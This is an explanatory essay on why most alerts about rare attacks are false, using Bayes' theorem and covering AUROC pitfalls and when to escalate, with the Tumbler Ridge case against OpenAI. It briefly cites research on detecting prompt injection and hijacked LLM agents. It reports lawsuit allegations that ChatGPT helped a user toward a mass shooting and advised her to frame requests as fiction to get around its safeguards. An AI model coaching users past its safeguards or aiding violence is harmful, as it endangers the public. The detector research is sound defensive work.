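# Rare attacks, severe alerts and low precision: when to escalate

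## Why most alerts about rare attacks are false

Organisations use automated detectors to search the activity on their computer systems for attacks, such as break-ins from outside, data theft by employees or attempts to take control of an AI agent. When a detector finds something suspicious, it raises an alert and someone has to decide what to do. Attacks are rare next to ordinary activity, so most alerts about them are false, even when the detector is good. This matters most where a real attack would do great harm. Even an alert about the theft of an entire customer database may be false 98 times out of 100. An organisation can handle such alerts in four main ways: act on every alert that would be severe if real, act only on the kinds of alert that are usually real, weigh the probability of an attack against the harm it would do, or look for more evidence before acting. To choose among these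 policies, it helps to know how often alerts are real and why so few are.

In an invented example, a company's systems handle 1,000,000 user sessions a month, 20 of which are attacks. One of its detection rules, Pattern A, flags bulk exports of data by administrator accounts. It flags 16 of the 20 attacks (80%). It also flags 0.1% of the 999,980 harmless sessions, or about 1,000, because administrators sometimes have good reasons to export data in bulk. The company therefore receives about 1,016 alerts a month from this rule, of which 16, or about 1.6%, are real attacks.

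| | Attacks | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Pattern A | 16 | 1,000 | 1,016 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 998,980 | 998,984 |
| Total | 20 | 999,980 | 1,000,000 |

A *pattern* is a kind of event that a detector or rule flags, and an *alert* is one occurrence of a pattern that is reported to someone. *Escalation* means passing an alert to a step that takes more resources or has more serious consequences, such as having an analyst review it, shutting down an account or calling the police. These steps differ so much that advice to "escalate" is incomplete unless it names the step.

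Four proportions describe how a pattern performs. The *base rate* is the share of all events examined that are attacks, here 20 in a million, or 0.002%. The *detection rate*, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the pattern flags, here 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless events that it flags, here 0.1%. *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 1.6%. More than 98% of the alerts in this example are therefore false, even though the false-positive rate is only 0.1%. The false-positive rate divides the 1,000 false alerts by the 999,980 harmless sessions, while the share of alerts that are false divides them by all 1,016 alerts. People easily confuse the two and take a false-positive rate of 0.1% to mean that one alert in a thousand is false.

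*Impact* is the loss if an alert is real and nobody acts on it, and *severity* is a rating of impact on a scale, for example from "low" to "critical". Neither affects precision. Pattern A's alerts would be real 1.6% of the time whether the exported file held ten addresses or ten million. Some writers use "risk" to mean impact alone, and others use it to mean probability multiplied by impact. A "high risk" label on an alert from Pattern A could therefore mean that a real theft would cause a large loss, or that the expected loss is large even after allowing for the false alerts. The first can be true without the second because most of the alerts are false.

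### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Precision is a conditional probability: the probability of an attack, given an alert. Bayes' theorem gives its value. There are two ways to compute the probability that a session is both an attack and flagged. One is to multiply the base rate by the detection rate. The other is to multiply the overall probability of an alert by the precision. The two products must be equal, so precision equals the base rate times the detection rate, divided by the overall probability of an alert. Every alert comes either from an attack or from a harmless session, and adding the two sources gives the full formula:

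precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. For Pattern A, the numerator is 0.00002 × 0.8, or 0.000016. False alerts add 0.99998 × 0.001, or about 0.001, to the denominator, which is more than sixty times the numerator. The result is 0.016, the same 1.6% as calculated from the counts.

The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds of an attack are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. If one writes the formula once for "attack, given an alert" and once for "no attack, given an alert" and divides the first by the second, the overall probability of an alert cancels, and what remains is

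odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, and it measures how strongly an alert indicates an attack. Pattern A's ratio is 0.8 / 0.001 = 800, so an alert is 800 times as common among attacks as among harmless sessions. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds of an attack before the alert were 1 to 49,999. Multiplying them by 800 gives odds of about 1 to 62, or about 62 false alerts for every real one.

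A Pattern A alert is very informative but probably false. It raises the probability of an attack from 0.002% to 1.6%, which may well be enough to justify a quick check. For an attack to be as likely as not, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 50,000. With a detection rate of 80%, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.0016%, or 16 false alerts a month instead of 1,000.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help. If Pattern A caught all 20 attacks, its precision would rise from 1.6% to 2.0%, whereas halving its false-positive rate would raise precision to 3.1%. A detection rate cannot exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed one divided by the false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, this means that if the false-positive rate is higher than the base rate, most alerts will be false however many attacks the detector catches. Pattern A's false-positive rate is 50 times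 the base rate.

Now suppose attacks fall from 20 to 1.25 per million sessions and the detector stays the same. Pattern A now flags an average of one attack per million sessions, along with the same 1,000 harmless sessions, so its precision is 0.1%. Its likelihood ratio is still 800. The total number of alerts falls only from 1,016 to 1,001, so anyone watching only alert volume would notice almost no change. The table shows Pattern A at these and some higher base rates.

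| Base rate | True alerts per million sessions | False alerts per million sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 20 per million | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1.25 per million | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The 50% row resembles a common kind of laboratory test where half the examples are attacks. A vendor could truthfully report 99.9% precision from such a test, but a customer with 20 attacks per million sessions would get 1.6% precision from the same rule.

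*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) contains a measured example of this mistake. One detector had a precision of 1.000 on a pool of data containing only the events it was meant to detect, and 0.910 on a pool where they made up 82%. Someone who assumed precision was fixed for the detector would average the two and expect 0.955 elsewhere. On a third pool, where the base rate was 10.5%, the measured precision was 0.183. Bayes' theorem predicted 0.177 from that pool's base rate and detection rate. A base rate of 10.5% is still thousands of times higher than the one in the Pattern A example, so reusing a precision figure in a search for rare attacks can produce a far larger error.

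### Axelsson's calculation for intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to the automated search of computer logs for break-ins. He asked how low such a system's false-positive rate must be for its alarms to be of any use.

He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that it writes 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day and experiences one or two attempted intrusions a day, and he used two in the calculation. The estimate of ten audit records per intrusion comes from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in the logs of SunOS, a Unix system. On these figures, 20 records in every million belong to an intrusion, which is a base rate of 0.002%, the same as in the Pattern A example.

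With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 100%, which Axelsson called unrealistically high, precision is 66%. (The 1999 text has "0.66%" by mistake.) With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, it is 58%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2% even if the detector catches every attack. Counting events gives the same result. If ten records make one event, the installation produces 100,000 events a day, and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 yields 100 false alarms. At most two alarms can be real, and 2 out of 102 is about 2%.

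Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits how useful a detection system can be, and that this rate must be on the order of 1 in 100,000 per event. He assumed a single security officer with other duties, and his conclusion also depends on his belief that such a person would soon learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false, even when there are few enough to investigate them all. Someone who thinks a 2% chance of an intrusion is well worth an officer's time can accept his arithmetic but reject the 1 in 100,000 requirement.

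Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and he had no measured frequency of intrusions to work from. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, however, most alarms would be false even if his base rate were off by a factor of ten. Precision would be about 17% if intrusions were ten times as common as he assumed, and about 0.2% if they were ten times as rare. The required false-positive rate is more sensitive because it changes in proportion to the base rate, so an installation with a tenth as many intrusions needs a rate of about 1 in 1,000,000 to reach the same precision. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more log records and intrusions were unlikely to multiply as quickly.

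Axelsson compared the requirement with published tests of detectors in a journal version the following year, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so on his assumptions only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. These included all the systems he compared that flagged unusual behaviour using a statistical profile. The best performers came close to 1 in 100,000, including one in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. He was cautious about that evaluation because it used simulated network traffic and he could not obtain the data. If the simulated background was more uniform than real traffic, the test would have understated the false-positive rates. A low enough rate was perhaps attainable for some kinds of attack, but the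 tests could not establish that detectors would maintain it in use.

### What accuracy and AUROC leave out

Descriptions of detectors rarely give precision at a realistic base rate. They more often give accuracy or a measure called AUROC, and both can look excellent even when nearly all alerts are false.

Axelsson's introductory example is a medical test that is 99% accurate, meaning that it gives the right answer for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who do not. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 100 people have the disease and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1% also test positive, which is 9,999 people. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

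Accuracy can also mean the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly. By this measure Pattern A is 99.9% accurate, because it is right about 16 attacks and 998,980 harmless sessions. A rule that never raised an alert would be right about all 999,980 harmless sessions and would score 99.998%. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, proposed that an efficient test must lead to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Pattern A fails this standard. But the standard treats a missed attack and a false alert as equally bad, which is a poor assumption when a missed attack loses a company its customer database and a false alert takes twenty minutes of an analyst's time. Overall accuracy is a bad guide here because the harmless cases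 dominate it and it ignores impact.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Most detectors give each event a score and flag the events that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

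The base rate does not affect AUROC because each comparison in the definition takes one attack and one harmless event, however many of each there are. The detection rate depends only on attacks and the false-positive rate only on harmless events, so adding a million more harmless events of the same kind would not change the curve. Precision does depend on the base rate, because it combines the two groups in the proportions in which they occur. Pattern A, a yes-or-no rule, has an AUROC of about 0.90 (counting ties as half) in both the top row of the table above, where 99.9% of its alerts are real, and the bottom row, where 0.1% are.

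Recent research on AI security provides real examples. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, report a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 whose precision is 0.076 when 2% of sessions are attacks and 0.0040 when 0.1% are. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, studied detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model disregard its instructions. Their strongest detector had an AUROC of 0.998. They calculated that its precision would be 0.893 if one input in ten were an attack and 0.070 if one in a thousand were. The odds form of Bayes' theorem explains the whole drop. The prior odds of an attack fall by a factor of 111, from 1:9 to 1:999, so the odds that an alert is real fall by the same factor, from about 8:1 to about 1:13.

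AUROC also covers the whole range of false-positive rates, from 0% to 100%. A team looking for rare attacks can use only the low end of that range, since even a 10% false-positive rate would produce far too many alerts. The detector with the higher AUROC can therefore be the worse one at the rates the team can use. Of the two best detectors that Shire and Kim trained, the one with the slightly higher AUROC (0.998 against 0.997) had the lower partial score (0.850 against 0.937) when they restricted the comparison to false-positive rates below 10%.

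AUROC is still useful because it measures how well a detector separates attacks from harmless events, which a buyer may want to know before the base rate is known. But it doesn't show what share of the alerts will be real. To estimate that share, an evaluation has to give the detection rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, together with a base rate. Similarly, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) ask in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* for tests of defences against deepfake fraud to report precision under an explicit base rate for the setting in which people will use the defence.

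### The base-rate fallacy

People commit the base-rate fallacy, or base-rate neglect, when they judge how likely something is from the evidence in a particular case and give little or no weight to how common it is in general. For example, someone might hear that Pattern A catches 80% of attacks and flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions, and infer from those rates alone that an alert is probably an attack.

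In a classic experiment reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave 85 people five short personality sketches and told them that the sketches came at random from the files of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Another 86 people read the same sketches but were told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Participants judged how likely each man was to be an engineer or a lawyer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the second group, whatever a sketch contains, so a sketch that implies a 50% probability in the first group implies 84% in the second. The average estimates for an engineer were 50% and 55%. For one sketch, designed to give no clue to the man's profession, the median estimate was 50% in both groups. When participants had no sketch at all, they gave the correct 30% and 70%. They understood the base rate but stopped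 using it once they had a description, even an uninformative one. A vivid account of a possible data theft in an alert seems likely to have a similar effect on the person who reads it, though the experiment did not test that.

How the numbers are presented makes a large difference. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that people reason badly with percentages because percentages hide the structure of the problem, and that counts of cases would make it easier. In their breast cancer screening example, 1% of women in a certain age group have breast cancer, 80% of those with cancer have a positive mammogram, and so do 9.6% of those without. In an earlier study they cite, 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability of cancer after a positive result between 70% and 80%. In counts, 10 out of 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of them test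 positive, as do 95 of the other 990. The probability is therefore 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. The counts already include the base rate, so the calculation needs only one addition and one division.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 such problems to 60 students in Salzburg who did not know Bayes' theorem. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used percentages and in 46% when they used counts. Counts also help experts. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the probability of cancer from percentages, and that 87% could after training to turn the percentages into counts.

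Giving people counts instead of percentages makes the fallacy less common, but most people still get the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs which found that 4% of answers were correct with percentages and 24% with counts. In their own experiment, Weber and colleagues found that many participants who received counts converted them back into percentages before calculating. This suggests that a security team would do better to give its analysts the finished count ("of 1,016 alerts like this one last month, 16 were attacks") than the rates needed to calculate it.

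## The case for escalating on severity alone

An organisation that escalates on severity alone acts on every alert that would mean a very harmful attack if real, regardless of how often such alerts are real. This doesn't have to involve the base-rate fallacy, because someone can know that more than 98% of Pattern A's alerts are false and still have good reason to look at all of them.

Suppose an analyst's check costs $100 and a data theft that nobody stops costs $500,000. If the check always stops a real theft, it pays for itself as long as at least one alert in 5,000 is real, a proportion known as the break-even precision. Pattern A's precision is far higher. Checking its 1,016 alerts costs the company $101,600 a month and prevents 16 thefts, which would have cost $8 million. If attacks became so rare that only one alert in a thousand was real, the company would still spend only about $100,000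 a month to save $500,000.

When missing an attack is this much worse than checking a false alert, the analyst should check whether 50% of the alerts are real or only 0.1%, so a good estimate of precision isn't needed. This helps because organisations often don't know the precision of their alerts about rare attacks. A company that has never suffered a certain kind of attack has no real alerts to count, and a long run of false ones is weaker evidence against the alerts than it seems. If one alert in 5,000 is real, there is still an 82% chance that the first 1,000 will all be false. A team that stops checking at that point because none has been real may be giving up a check worth doing.

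People may also be held accountable for ignoring a severe warning. In January 2018 a caller told the FBI's tip line that a young man in Florida owned guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The FBI later admitted that its staff had not passed the tip to the Miami field office, though its procedures required them to. Less than six weeks after the call, the man killed 17 people at a school in Parkland. In 2022 the US government agreed, without admitting fault, to pay survivors and families $127.5 million, far more than following up the tip would have cost.

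### The one percent doctrine

The best-known statement of the position comes from counterterrorism. Suskind (2006), in *The One Percent Doctrine*, describes a White House briefing in November 2001 about Pakistani nuclear scientists who had met Osama bin Laden. By his account, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that they were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Cheney added that the response mattered, not the analysis or the weight of the evidence. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, made a similar argument about Iraq in a CNN interview in September 2002. She said there would always be some uncertainty about how soon Iraq could obtain nuclear weapons, but "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud".

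A 1% chance of nuclear terrorism is alarmingly high and would justify a great deal. One early response was also inexpensive. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, flew to Pakistan to press its president to act on the matter. But the words Suskind attributes to Cheney treat a 1% chance as a certainty, which the arithmetic doesn't support. If an attack were certain, any response that prevented it would be worthwhile as long as it cost less than the attack. If the chance is 1%, the response has to cost less than a hundredth as much. Treating 1% as a certainty makes no difference to responses below that threshold, which are worthwhile either way, but it wrongly approves every response that costs between a hundredth of the loss and the whole of it.

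Sunstein (2007), in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, objected that the doctrine ignores the burdens and dangers of responding to a remote threat. Suskind wrote that the doctrine influenced the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. The war is an imperfect test of the doctrine, because officials had claimed to be far more than 1% sure. Still, it killed well over 100,000 people, and the severity of the feared attack alone could not justify a response of that size.

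### Declining a task and reporting a person

Anthropic applies similar reasoning to a much less drastic step, declining a request, in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Because Claude usually cannot verify who is asking, Anthropic advises it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some tasks are "so high-risk" that Claude should decline them even if only one asker in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the help to harm others. "Risk" here means impact alone, since Anthropic states the probability separately. Anthropic adds that other tasks are acceptable even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large. So probability still counts, and severity is decisive only when it is extreme.

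Refusing a request is very different from reporting the person who made it, even when the probability and impact of an attack are the same. Suppose a million people ask a question and one of them wants the answer for a weapon that could kill thousands. If a refusal costs each harmless person the equivalent of $1, refusing everyone costs about $1 million, which is a small price for stopping the attacker. Reporting all million to the police, at $1,000 of police time per report, would cost $1 billion and put 999,999 innocent people under suspicion.

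Anthropic sets a much stricter standard for reporting than for declining a task. For now, it wants Claude to treat reporting human misconduct to outside parties without authorisation as essentially ruled out, partly because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough and because mistakes could be serious. The one-in-a-million passage therefore supports treating severity as a reason to decline a task, but not as a reason to call the police.

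### The Tumbler Ridge case

A Canadian case involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made the choice between severity and evidence a public dispute. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February 2026. In June 2025 an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for referral required.

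On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. O'Leary wrote that the company then shared this account with the police.

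OpenAI has also confirmed that under its new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its referral criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months before her letter. It had made the criteria more flexible because a person planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

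It is less certain what happened inside the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account, in which the user described scenarios involving gun violence, and that some of them wanted to call the Canadian police but the company's leaders decided against it. The Next Web reports this as fact. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) says British Columbia makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit that relies on the Journal's reporting and on whistleblowers. In the column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the Korean lawyer Jung (2026) writes that OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision, and that no one has yet proved how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral, or whether one would have prevented the killings.

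The two sides also disagree about what ChatGPT did. The plaintiffs allege that it helped the user 3D-print a high-capacity magazine and produced elaborate mass shooting scenarios (CBS News, *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*, 2026). Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT also advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting such scenarios as fictional or hypothetical (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

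The mother of a badly injured girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in a federal court in San Francisco in April, and pupils and school staff filed 30 more in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). The provincial government sued on 21 September. It wants OpenAI to pay the province's recovery costs and a court order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

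Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI first argued the cases belonged in British Columbia's courts. On 7 December it asked the American courts to dismiss them, saying it had no legal duty to alert the police. It contrasted its position with that of a psychotherapist whose patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person. Even the therapist's duty depends on more than severity, because the threat must also endanger someone in particular. Jung thinks the courts will have to decide whether OpenAI's own threshold was as careful as the law requires.

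OpenAI passed the alert to human reviewers and then closed the account, and neither step required proof that an attack was coming. The dispute is about whether it should also have reported the user to the police, which it would do only with evidence that the threat was credible and imminent. Those who say it should have reported her because of what she might do are asking it to apply the standard for a review or a ban to a step that can lead to an arrest.

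### One case and 200 referrals

If the user in this case had never harmed anyone, almost nobody outside OpenAI would have heard of the account or of the decision to ban it without a referral. Judging a policy of reporting such accounts requires knowing how many similar accounts belonged to people who were writing fiction, expressing anger or testing the chatbot, and OpenAI has not published that number.

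Whether OpenAI should report accounts like this one depends heavily on how many belong to real attackers. American regulators value a prevented death at more than $10 million, so eight deaths represent a loss of at least $80 million. Suppose that each false report costs $10,000, counting police time and the harm to an innocent person, and that the police would prevent one in ten of the attacks reported to them. Reporting would then break even if one report in 800 concerned a real attacker. If one in a hundred of these accounts belonged to an attacker, OpenAI should report them all. If the figure were one in a hundred thousand, each $8 million of expected benefit would cost $1 billion. The facts of Tumbler Ridge are compatible with either rate, and the $10,000 figure is invented and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

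The reported advice about fiction makes the problem harder. If attack planners describe their plans as stories, their conversations will resemble those of crime writers and players of violent games. OpenAI can catch more planners by giving less weight to a fictional setting, but it will also flag more writers, who almost certainly far outnumber the planners.

The June 2025 decision should also be judged by the evidence the reviewers had at the time. Part of the argument in court concerns changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 and how it then responded to the user. Those conversations took place months after the ban, so they cannot show that the reviewers misjudged the first account, although they may help to show that ChatGPT was unsafe or that OpenAI should have found the second account.

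OpenAI has not published enough about its later referrals to supply the missing evidence. The company announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many users or conversations the referrals came from. OpenAI's statement would be true whether two of 200 referrals concerned real plots, a precision of 1%, or 100 did, a precision of 50%.

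OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's side of the conversations. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have kept an innocent man in custody for nearly two months, and counting referrals doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

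*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to publishing how many referrals proved correct. Even that figure would need careful interpretation, because a plot that police stop early can look much like one that would never have gone ahead.

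### Ten million terrorism tips

The FBI has far more experience of acting on severity. After the attacks of September 2001, it adopted a policy of following up every terrorism lead, even when this took agents away from other work. Mueller and Stewart (2016) write in *Chasing Ghosts* that American police and intelligence agencies have followed up more than ten million tips, and that fewer than one in 10,000 turned out to be more than a false alarm. They add that most of the productive leads exposed plots that were trivial or had not got beyond aspiration.

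These figures imply fewer than about 1,000 real leads among ten million tips. If each follow-up cost only $100, the agencies would have spent at least $1 million for each real lead. At $1,000 per follow-up, which is more plausible given the interviews and records searches, they would have spent at least $10 million. That spending might still be reasonable if every real lead prevented a death, but it is much harder to defend if most led only to people who talked about violence and had no means of carrying it out. Mueller and Stewart therefore question the impact of the leads as well as their precision. They put an American's chance of being killed by a terrorist within the country at about one in four million a year. They accept that there are real terrorists to find, but ask whether the search is worth its cost.

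Some evidence supports the FBI's policy. In *Building on Clues*, Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2010) studied 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009 and found that more than 80% of the foiled plots came to light through observations by law enforcement or the public. A policy of ignoring tips because most are false would have missed some of these plots. But the study started from known plots, so it cannot show how many useless tips the agencies handled for each useful one, or whether quickly sorting the tips would have kept the useful ones.

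The proportion of leads that are "real" also depends on how the word is defined. In 2008, the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General audited Guardian, the system in which the FBI records possible terrorist threats. Guardian received about 108,000 reports of threats, suspicious incidents and encounters with people on watchlists between July 2004 and November 2007. The overwhelming majority had no connection with terrorism, yet reports in Guardian led the FBI to open more than 600 criminal and terrorism investigations in the 15 months from October 2006. If reports arrived at a steady rate, about 1.5% of them led to an investigation, which is more than a hundred times the proportion that Mueller and Stewart give. Both figures can be right, because opening an investigation requires much less evidence than establishing a terrorist plot, and Guardian held only part of the information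 that agencies received.

Defenders of the policy can also argue that it deters people who would otherwise have planned attacks, an effect that a count of tips doesn't measure. If deterrence is strong, following up false leads does some good, and Mueller and Stewart's ratio understates the value of the work. But deterrence is hard to measure, and an agency could use it to justify any number of false alarms.

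Following up every lead does not guarantee that an agency will recognise the real ones. Russian intelligence warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev in 2011. Agents carried out an assessment, found no link to terrorism and closed it. Two years later he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people. The FBI had followed up as the severity of the threat required, but this did not prevent the attack. Any calculation based on a $100 check always stopping a $500,000 theft leaves out this possibility.

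### Blame and hindsight

Cases like Boston, Parkland and Tumbler Ridge put strong pressure on organisations to escalate. When an organisation dismisses a real warning, there are victims, documents and often a lawsuit. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier called OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation inexcusable and disgraceful. The Next Web argued that the executives who decided against making a report got it "catastrophically wrong". Companies don't get such coverage when they report harmless people to the police.

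An organisation that knows it will have to explain its decisions is more likely to read its alerts and record its reasons, so some of this pressure is useful. A person in charge can also reasonably ask how "we thought it was probably nothing" would sound after a disaster. But people who already know the outcome are poor judges of how likely it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) found that participants who were told the outcome of an event rated that outcome as more likely than participants who were not told, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them.

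Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a decision closer to the present question. They asked one group whether a city should take a precaution against a flood, and about three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Another group was told that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. Knowing about the flood led most of them to judge the city negligent for a decision that most of the first group had thought sensible.

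Blame is therefore a poor measure of the harm a missed alert does to society. People assigning blame overestimate how foreseeable the attack was, and they overlook most of the harm from false reports, which falls on people outside the organisation. A company that reports a harmless customer may lose very little, while the customer may face a police search. A company that considers only the blame it might receive will report too many people.

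A company that wanted only to avoid blame might also decide not to search for threats at all. Jung observes that a company that screens its users' conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks, because it can be said to control the danger. It may then face a negligence claim if it fails to report someone, or a claim that it violated their privacy if it does report them.

### When severity is enough

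Severity alone is a good reason to act if the step takes little work, there are few alerts and the loss would be very large. An analyst's check of Pattern A meets all three conditions. At 20 minutes each, its 1,016 alerts take about 340 hours a month, roughly the working time of two people. If the company has 50 rules that each produce as many "critical" alerts, it needs about 100 analysts. If it has only ten analysts, each check takes time away from another alert that would be just as severe if real, and they can't use severity to decide which of the two to open first.

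The policy also assumes some minimum precision. In the example of the $100 check and the $500,000 theft, at least one alert in 5,000 has to be real for the checks to be worth their cost. If only one in a million were, the company would spend $100 million for each theft it prevented. Not knowing the exact precision is no reason to skip the check, but a team needs some reason to think it isn't that low. That reason could be known attacks that would have triggered the rule, or a plausible account of how an attack would trigger it.

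The check must also be able to prevent the loss. If it stopped only one real theft in ten, the break-even precision would rise from one in 5,000 to one in 500. Pattern A would still meet that threshold, but a rule with one real alert in 1,000 no longer would.

A mistaken report to the police usually does considerable harm, much of it to an innocent person. When the feared attack could kill many people, reporting can still be justified even if the report is probably wrong. But whoever makes it needs some evidence that such reports are correct once in a few hundred times rather than once in a hundred thousand, and the severity of the attack is not evidence of that.

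## The case for requiring precision before escalation

Under a minimum-precision rule, an alert can lead to a given step only if at least a fixed share of similar alerts, such as 10% or 50%, are real. The rule applies regardless of how harmful a real attack would be. Its defenders argue that false alerts use up the time a team needs to find real attacks. They also argue that false alerts harm innocent people when the step is a search or an arrest.

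### How false alerts displace real ones

In the earlier examples, an analyst took 20 minutes to check a Pattern A alert. Suppose that a proper check takes an hour but still costs about $100, and that the company's analysts have 300 hours a month. Pattern A produces 1,016 alerts. If the analysts open them in the order they arrive, they get through about 30% of them and find about five of the 16 thefts. The other 11 are among the 716 alerts that nobody opens, so the company loses that data even though its software flagged the thefts.

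When a team has more alerts than it can read, the number of attacks it finds is the number of alerts it reads multiplied by their precision. The team's hours limit how many alerts it can read, so it can find more attacks only if precision rises. A rule that flags fewer attacks can therefore help the team find more. Suppose the company narrows Pattern A to exports that leave its own network, and the narrower rule flags 12 of the 20 attacks along with 180 harmless sessions. The detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, but precision is 6.3% and the analysts can read all 192 alerts, so they find 12 thefts instead of five.

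Analysts who investigate a noisy pattern also have less time for other patterns. Suppose Pattern B flags administrators who log in from two distant countries within an hour. It raises only 12 alerts a month, but three of them detect thefts that Pattern A misses. If the analysts treat both patterns alike because both are "critical", they will probably find only one of Pattern B's three thefts. If they start with Pattern B, they find all three in 12 hours, whereas 12 hours on Pattern A would find an average of 0.2 thefts.

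| How the analysts use up to 300 hours | Alerts read | Thefts found (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A only, in order of arrival | 300 | 4.7 |
| Patterns A and B, in order of arrival | 300 | 5.5 |
| Pattern B first, then Pattern A | 300 | 7.5 |
| Pattern B, then the narrower Pattern A | 204 | 15 |

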